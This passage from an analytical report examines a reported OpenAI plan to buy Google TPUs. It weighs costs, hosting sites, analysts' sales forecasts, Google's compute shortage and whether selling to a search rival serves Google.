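If "resell" means renting out bare computing capacity, the argument is weak. OpenAI is short of computing power, so it would have little to spare. Customers can also already rent TPUs from Google, and will be able to rent them from Oracle from 2027. OpenAI would have to offer something extra or accept a thin margin.

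The argument is stronger if it refers to OpenAI's normal business. When OpenAI charges for an answer from one of its models, it is in a sense reselling computing time with its own software added. Whether reselling more computing time this way would be profitable depends on future demand.

As a rough estimate, OpenAI's forecast revenue of $350 billion for 2030 is about $11.7 billion for each of the 30 gigawatts it plans to have by then. At $26 billion, a gigawatt of TPUs would cost $5.2 billion a year over five years, leaving $6.5 billion a year for buildings, electricity, staff and everything else. If revenue reached only half the forecast, $0.6 billion would be left, and the capacity would almost certainly lose money.

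The estimate treats all capacity as equally productive, although OpenAI uses some of it for research and training that earn nothing directly. LeMagIT is therefore right that the returns are risky. But OpenAI's orders from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom carry the same risk, so this is mainly an objection to the size of OpenAI's expansion. It would be an objection to TPUs specifically only if they cost more than other chips for the same work.

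### Where the chips could go

TPUs delivered in 2027 would need a building with power that year, but neither the Ohio campus nor OpenAI's own site in Georgia will be ready before 2028. TPUs delivered later could go to Georgia, which has no known restriction on which chips it can use, but not to the part of the Ohio campus reserved for Nvidia.

Oracle is the best match on timing, because it will start installing TPUs in 2027. It also already provides data centres for OpenAI, and LeMagIT's summary mentions Oracle's cloud as OpenAI's partner. But no public source confirms that OpenAI's TPUs would go to an Oracle site. Oracle has presented TPUs as an option for its customers in general. 财联社 reports that Mahesh Thiagarajan, who runs Oracle's cloud infrastructure business, said the choice would let customers match hardware to each AI workload.

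Google could also host the chips itself, or OpenAI could hire a specialist such as Fluidstack, which works with Anthropic. Hosting at Google might be the quickest option because its buildings and networks already suit TPUs. But it would give Google the most control, and OpenAI would lose much of the protection that comes with owning the chips.

### How much one gigawatt would change

Nobody has reported a quantity, so the table below compares hypothetical order sizes with OpenAI's 12 gigawatts of existing and planned Nvidia equipment.

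| Hypothetical TPU order | TPUs as a share of TPUs and Nvidia chips together |
|---|---|
| 20 megawatts | 0.2% |
| 1 gigawatt | 7.7% |
| 2 gigawatts | 14.3% |
| 4.5 gigawatts, the size of Anthropic's two announced agreements | 27.3% |

One gigawatt would be a very large purchase, but TPUs would make up only about 8% of the combined capacity. That figure is a share of electric power, so the TPUs' share of computing could be higher or lower.

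On the present evidence, OpenAI plans to buy TPUs "alongside Nvidia", as Constantin's headline puts it, and claims that it is leaving Nvidia are wrong. Kitson calls the plan a strategic shift, but OpenAI had begun to reduce its reliance on Nvidia a year earlier. Nvidia accounts for 40% of the capacity in OpenAI's announced plans with Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Amazon (12 of roughly 30 gigawatts). Adding a gigawatt of TPUs would lower that only to 39%.

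Nvidia's share can also fall while its sales to OpenAI rise. Its planned capacity for OpenAI grew in the year to August 2026, even as OpenAI signed up other suppliers. A cut to the planned 12 gigawatts would be much better evidence that OpenAI is leaving Nvidia than an order for TPUs, and no such cut was publicly known by early December 2026.

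## Whether selling to OpenAI serves Google

Google has not publicly explained why it would sell TPUs to OpenAI, but it has explained why it supplies Anthropic, another competitor. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, said this follows naturally from Google being a "platform company" (Kan, Brookhart et al., 2026, *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*). A company that supplies every AI lab earns money whichever lab wins. But Google doesn't have enough TPUs for everyone, so it has to weigh what OpenAI would pay against the value of using the same chips elsewhere.

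### What Google would earn

Google doesn't publish its prices for TPUs, so any estimate of its profit on them relies on analysts' assumptions. In August 2026, Morgan Stanley raised its assumed price from $20 billion to $27 billion per gigawatt and its assumed gross margin from 20% to 30%, according to 金融界's *AI推理时代，TPU需求炸裂式扩张!* (2026). It did so because of a potential commitment to supply about a million TPUs for around $35 billion. Kan and colleagues, writing for SemiAnalysis, assume a price of about $35 billion per gigawatt and an operating margin in the low 30s.

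A one-gigawatt sale to OpenAI would earn Google a gross profit of about $8 billion on Morgan Stanley's assumptions, or an operating profit of about $11 billion on SemiAnalysis'. Either profit would equal 4% to 6% of the roughly $200 billion Alphabet plans to spend on capital projects in 2026.

Google would probably earn more by renting out the same chips. In September, Google Cloud CEO Thomas Kurian said that Google's AI servers pay for themselves in less than two years on average, and that TPUs take half as long as GPUs. Most of Google's infrastructure business, by contract value, is on five-year terms, more than twice the average payback time (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud CEO*).

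Under Morgan Stanley's assumptions, a gigawatt of TPUs costs Google about $19 billion. If Google rented the chips out and recovered that cost in two years, five years of rent would bring in about $47 billion, $28 billion more than the chips cost. Kurian did not say which expenses the payback period covers, so buildings and electricity may use up much of that $28 billion. Even so, a sale makes the most sense when Google lacks the buildings, power or cash to run the chips itself.

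A sale is safer in one respect, because Google loses nothing if OpenAI pays on delivery and later cuts back. But Google has to pay for the parts first. Alphabet is building up an inventory of TPU systems for sale, according to Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker*, and that ties up cash while Alphabet's free cash flow is already negative.

### Analysts' forecasts of TPU sales

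Forecasts of direct TPU sales rose steeply in 2026. The bank Citizens expected about $25 billion in 2027, according to AllMind AI's *Citizens reiterates Alphabet stock rating on TPU chip sales outlook*. By August, Morgan Stanley expected more than three times as much. In October, the investment bank Evercore ISI forecast sales of $113 billion in 2028 (EconoTimes, *Evercore Sees Google TPU Sales Reaching $113 Billion in 2028*, 2026), and an unnamed institution forecast more than $135 billion in TPU-related sales that year (金融界, *谷歌(GOOGL.US)TPU一年扩容至四款，剑指英伟达！机构预计2028年相关销售额将突破1350亿美元*, 2026).

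| Forecaster | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | Known assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens, earlier in 2026 | $3 billion | $25 billion | Not given | None |
| Morgan Stanley (Brian Nowak), August | Not given | $84 billion | $108 billion | 3.2 gigawatts in 2027 and 4.2 in 2028; 30% gross margin; no cloud rental |
| SemiAnalysis (Kan and colleagues), August | $1.2 billion in the second quarter | About $120 billion | Not given | About $35 billion per gigawatt |
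| Evercore ISI, October | Not given | $75 billion | $113 billion | Outside customers only |
| Unnamed analyst in Parekh's chart, October | Not given | Not given | $138 billion | None |
| Unnamed institution, November | $12 billion | Not given | More than $135 billion | Includes related software and hardware; no cloud rental |

SemiAnalysis and Morgan Stanley disagree mainly about price. At $35 billion per gigawatt, $120 billion would buy 3.4 gigawatts, close to Nowak's 3.2.

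The source of the $138 billion estimate is unclear. Parekh published it on 29 October and credited it only to "one analyst", and no earlier publication is known. The closest match is the forecast of more than $135 billion that 金融界 reported on 9 November, which may be the same estimate. The 金融界 article quotes the analyst Mandeep Singh on TPU prices and margins, so Singh may have made the forecast, but the article does not say so.

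It is also unclear whether the $138 billion is based on more chips than Nowak assumes. It would correspond to 5.3 gigawatts at the $26 billion per gigawatt implied by Nowak's revenue figures, but only 3.9 gigawatts at SemiAnalysis' price.

Morgan Stanley, SemiAnalysis and Evercore made their forecasts before the news about OpenAI. An OpenAI order would lift sales above those forecasts only if Google could get more chips made. Otherwise OpenAI would take some of the chips that analysts already expected Google to sell.

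### Effects on the cost of TPUs and on Nvidia

A single order would save Google little on design costs per chip, though Pichai has argued that larger volumes give Google economies of scale. Google plans to order 12 million to 15 million of its next-generation TPUs for 2028, according to a Fubon Research note described in Tom's Hardware's *Google could build more AI accelerators than Nvidia sells in 2028*. At Morgan Stanley's prices, a gigawatt of TPUs is roughly 770,000 chips. If the design cost $2 billion (an invented figure), spreading it over 12.77 million chips instead of 12 million would save about $10 per chip, and each chip sells for around $35,000.

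Google can save far more by changing how it buys memory. Broadcom adds 15% to 20% to the price of the high-bandwidth memory it buys for TPUs, according to Counterpoint Research's *MediaTek to Contribute 1 in 4 AI ASIC Server Compute Shipments*. Google avoids this markup on a new chip, made with the Taiwanese designer MediaTek, by buying the memory itself. If the memory in one chip cost $5,000, Google would save $750 to $1,000. But Google doesn't need OpenAI's order to make this change, because its own volumes already justify it.

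A firm order from OpenAI could be more useful to Google as help in reserving factory capacity. TSMC's packaging lines are sold out through 2027, and Google has reportedly booked Intel to package more than 3 million TPUs in 2028 (James, 2026, *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs*). Such bookings are less risky if Google already has a buyer for some of the chips.

Google also wants more outside engineers to write software for TPUs, but this can happen slowly. Jump Trading, a trading firm, tested TPUs for years before signing a larger contract about a year ago, its technology chief, Alex Davies, told the original source of 金融界's report. The firm now has thousands of TPUs but still trains mainly on Nvidia's chips. OpenAI's engineers would find faults in Google's compiler, which Google could then fix for all TPU users. But OpenAI would probably keep its own kernels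 private, and Anthropic's use of TPUs already shows other buyers that a leading lab can rely on them.

The order would do little to weaken Nvidia while Nvidia can sell every GPU it makes. Singh estimates that TPUs cost about 30% less than Nvidia's GPUs for similar throughput, which could force Nvidia to cut prices once supply catches up with demand. Price cuts would weaken a competitor of Google's and lower what Google pays for the Nvidia GPUs it buys for its cloud.

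### Google's own shortage

Google says it supplies its own leading models first. In July 2026, Pichai told investors that the "first priority" was "allocating what we need to compete at the frontier", Ghoshal reports.

Pichai went further in a podcast published on 20 October, a week before the news about OpenAI. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, gets computing power first, and Google Cloud is "forgoing short-term revenues" as a result, according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026). Pichai called this priority non-negotiable, according to 龙, in *谷歌CEO最新访谈*.

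Some Google researchers nevertheless say they can't get enough chips. Bloomberg's Julia Love found that they had to compete for TPUs because Google had sold so much capacity to Anthropic and Meta (The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity*). CNBC reported in August that some could not get the chips they needed for ambitious projects, and The Next Web's *Google Cloud is booming by selling the AI chips* links this shortage to a series of departures from the company.

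These accounts are compatible with Pichai's, because Google can give its main Gemini models everything they need and still make researchers with more speculative ideas wait. Pichai also argued that some scarcity is good for researchers because it pushes them to find more efficient methods.

Noam Shazeer, a prominent researcher whom Google had paid $2.7 billion to bring back in 2024, left for OpenAI after a dispute over computing power. *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* (Clark, Woo and colleagues, 2026) reports that he told a team shortly before he left that Google had cut the team's computing allocation. Google had given the computing power to another project, not to a customer, so the case is evidence of scarcity but not of harm from TPU sales.

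The shortage also affects paying customers. In June, the Financial Times reported that Google had limited Meta's use of Gemini because demand exceeded capacity, and that Meta had told its staff to conserve tokens (Constantin 2026, *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta*).

Kan and colleagues make the harshest criticism of Google's sales. They estimate that more than 20% of all TPUs shipped between July 2026 and the end of 2027 will go to Anthropic as direct sales, on top of the hundreds of thousands it rents. In their view, Google should have kept the right to take capacity back for DeepMind, as they believe Meta and SpaceX do when they rent out spare computing power. Their conclusion that DeepMind had practically no chance of producing a leading model again was premature, because Google has since released Gemini 4, one of the strongest public models. Their concern about giving up capacity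 still holds, since Google can't recall chips it has sold.

Google would probably struggle to supply OpenAI with many TPUs in the near future. Google said with its October results that customers had already contracted for every available TPU, 金融界 reports. Pichai had earlier said that a new customer would find it "incredibly difficult" to get capacity for 2027. If OpenAI has not already reserved chips, a large delivery in 2027 would mean taking them from someone else.

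### Whether OpenAI could get the same chips elsewhere

Refusing to sell would not necessarily hold OpenAI back. If OpenAI could buy equivalent GPUs from Nvidia, it would have the same computing power, and Google would only have lost a sale. This reasoning assumes that OpenAI can find a substitute and that Google can fill the order without giving up chips it needs.

In the following invented example, Google and OpenAI each have 100 units of computing power, and OpenAI wants to buy 10 more from Google.

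| Situation | Google / OpenAI if Google sells | Google / OpenAI if Google refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Chips are plentiful | 100 / 110 | 100 / 110 |
| All chips are short, and OpenAI finds no substitute | 90 / 110 | 100 / 100 |
| All chips are short, but OpenAI outbids other buyers for GPUs | 90 / 110 | 100 / 110 |
| OpenAI's order lets Google get 10 more units made | 100 / 110 | 100 / 100 |

When chips are plentiful, selling them to OpenAI doesn't weaken Google's position against it. When all kinds are scarce and OpenAI can't get chips elsewhere, the sale turns a tie into a 20-unit lead for OpenAI. If chips are scarce but OpenAI can outbid other companies for GPUs, the sale doesn't strengthen OpenAI, but it still leaves Google with 10 fewer units.

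Conditions in late 2026 are closest to the two middle cases. Nvidia can't meet demand either, so OpenAI could probably replace some of the TPUs but not all of them. A lack of money is less likely to stop OpenAI than a lack of chips. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing power for leading labs.

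Google could take the chips from its cloud customers instead of from Gemini. DeepMind would lose no chips, but Google would give up rental income that is probably worth more than the profit on the sale.

The last case in the table is the most attractive for Google's chip business, but it takes time. Pichai said that Google plans its computing supply two to three years ahead and that today's supply reflects decisions made in 2024. He has also said that the number of silicon wafers entering production limits supply and that spending can't quickly change this, and he doubts that memory makers can expand much in the short term (PPC Land). An order placed now could pay for additional production in 2028 or later, when OpenAI might also find it easier to buy chips elsewhere. A sale for delivery in 2027 is much more likely to take chips away from Google's own models or customers.

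Whether the sale serves Google also depends on how OpenAI uses the chips. Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Most of that went on research and development, and less than a third went on serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). If OpenAI divided its TPUs in a similar way, most of them would help it build future competitors to Gemini.

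### How OpenAI differs from Anthropic

Google already supplies chips to a competitor, Anthropic, on a very large scale, but it also owns part of Anthropic. If Google held 10% of Anthropic and additional TPUs raised Anthropic's value by $50 billion, Google would gain $5 billion in addition to its profit on the chips. Google has no known stake in OpenAI. Microsoft and Nvidia, which compete with Google in cloud computing and AI chips, hold shares in OpenAI and would benefit from its growth.

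OpenAI also threatens Google's main business more directly than Anthropic does. ChatGPT competes with Google Search for ordinary users, and advertising in search results is Alphabet's largest source of income. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, where it competes with Gemini and Google Cloud's AI products but takes few searches away from Google.

OpenAI and Anthropic may also want the same chips. 金融界 describes Anthropic's possible TPU spending of up to $150 billion between 2028 and 2031 as an option to buy. If Google has to keep chips available for that option, it will have fewer for OpenAI in the years when extra production should become possible. Favouring OpenAI could then hurt Anthropic, in which Google has invested.

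Selling to OpenAI would make Google's chip business less dependent on Anthropic. A second very large customer would help if Anthropic lost ground to its competitors, because OpenAI would likely be among those that gained. It would help much less in a general slump, when both labs might cut their spending.

Google could reduce the disadvantages through the terms of a sale. It could take part of the payment in OpenAI shares, which would give it a stake in OpenAI's success, as it has in Anthropic's. It could also schedule most deliveries for 2028 or later, or withhold its most powerful TPUs, as it reportedly did in 2025.
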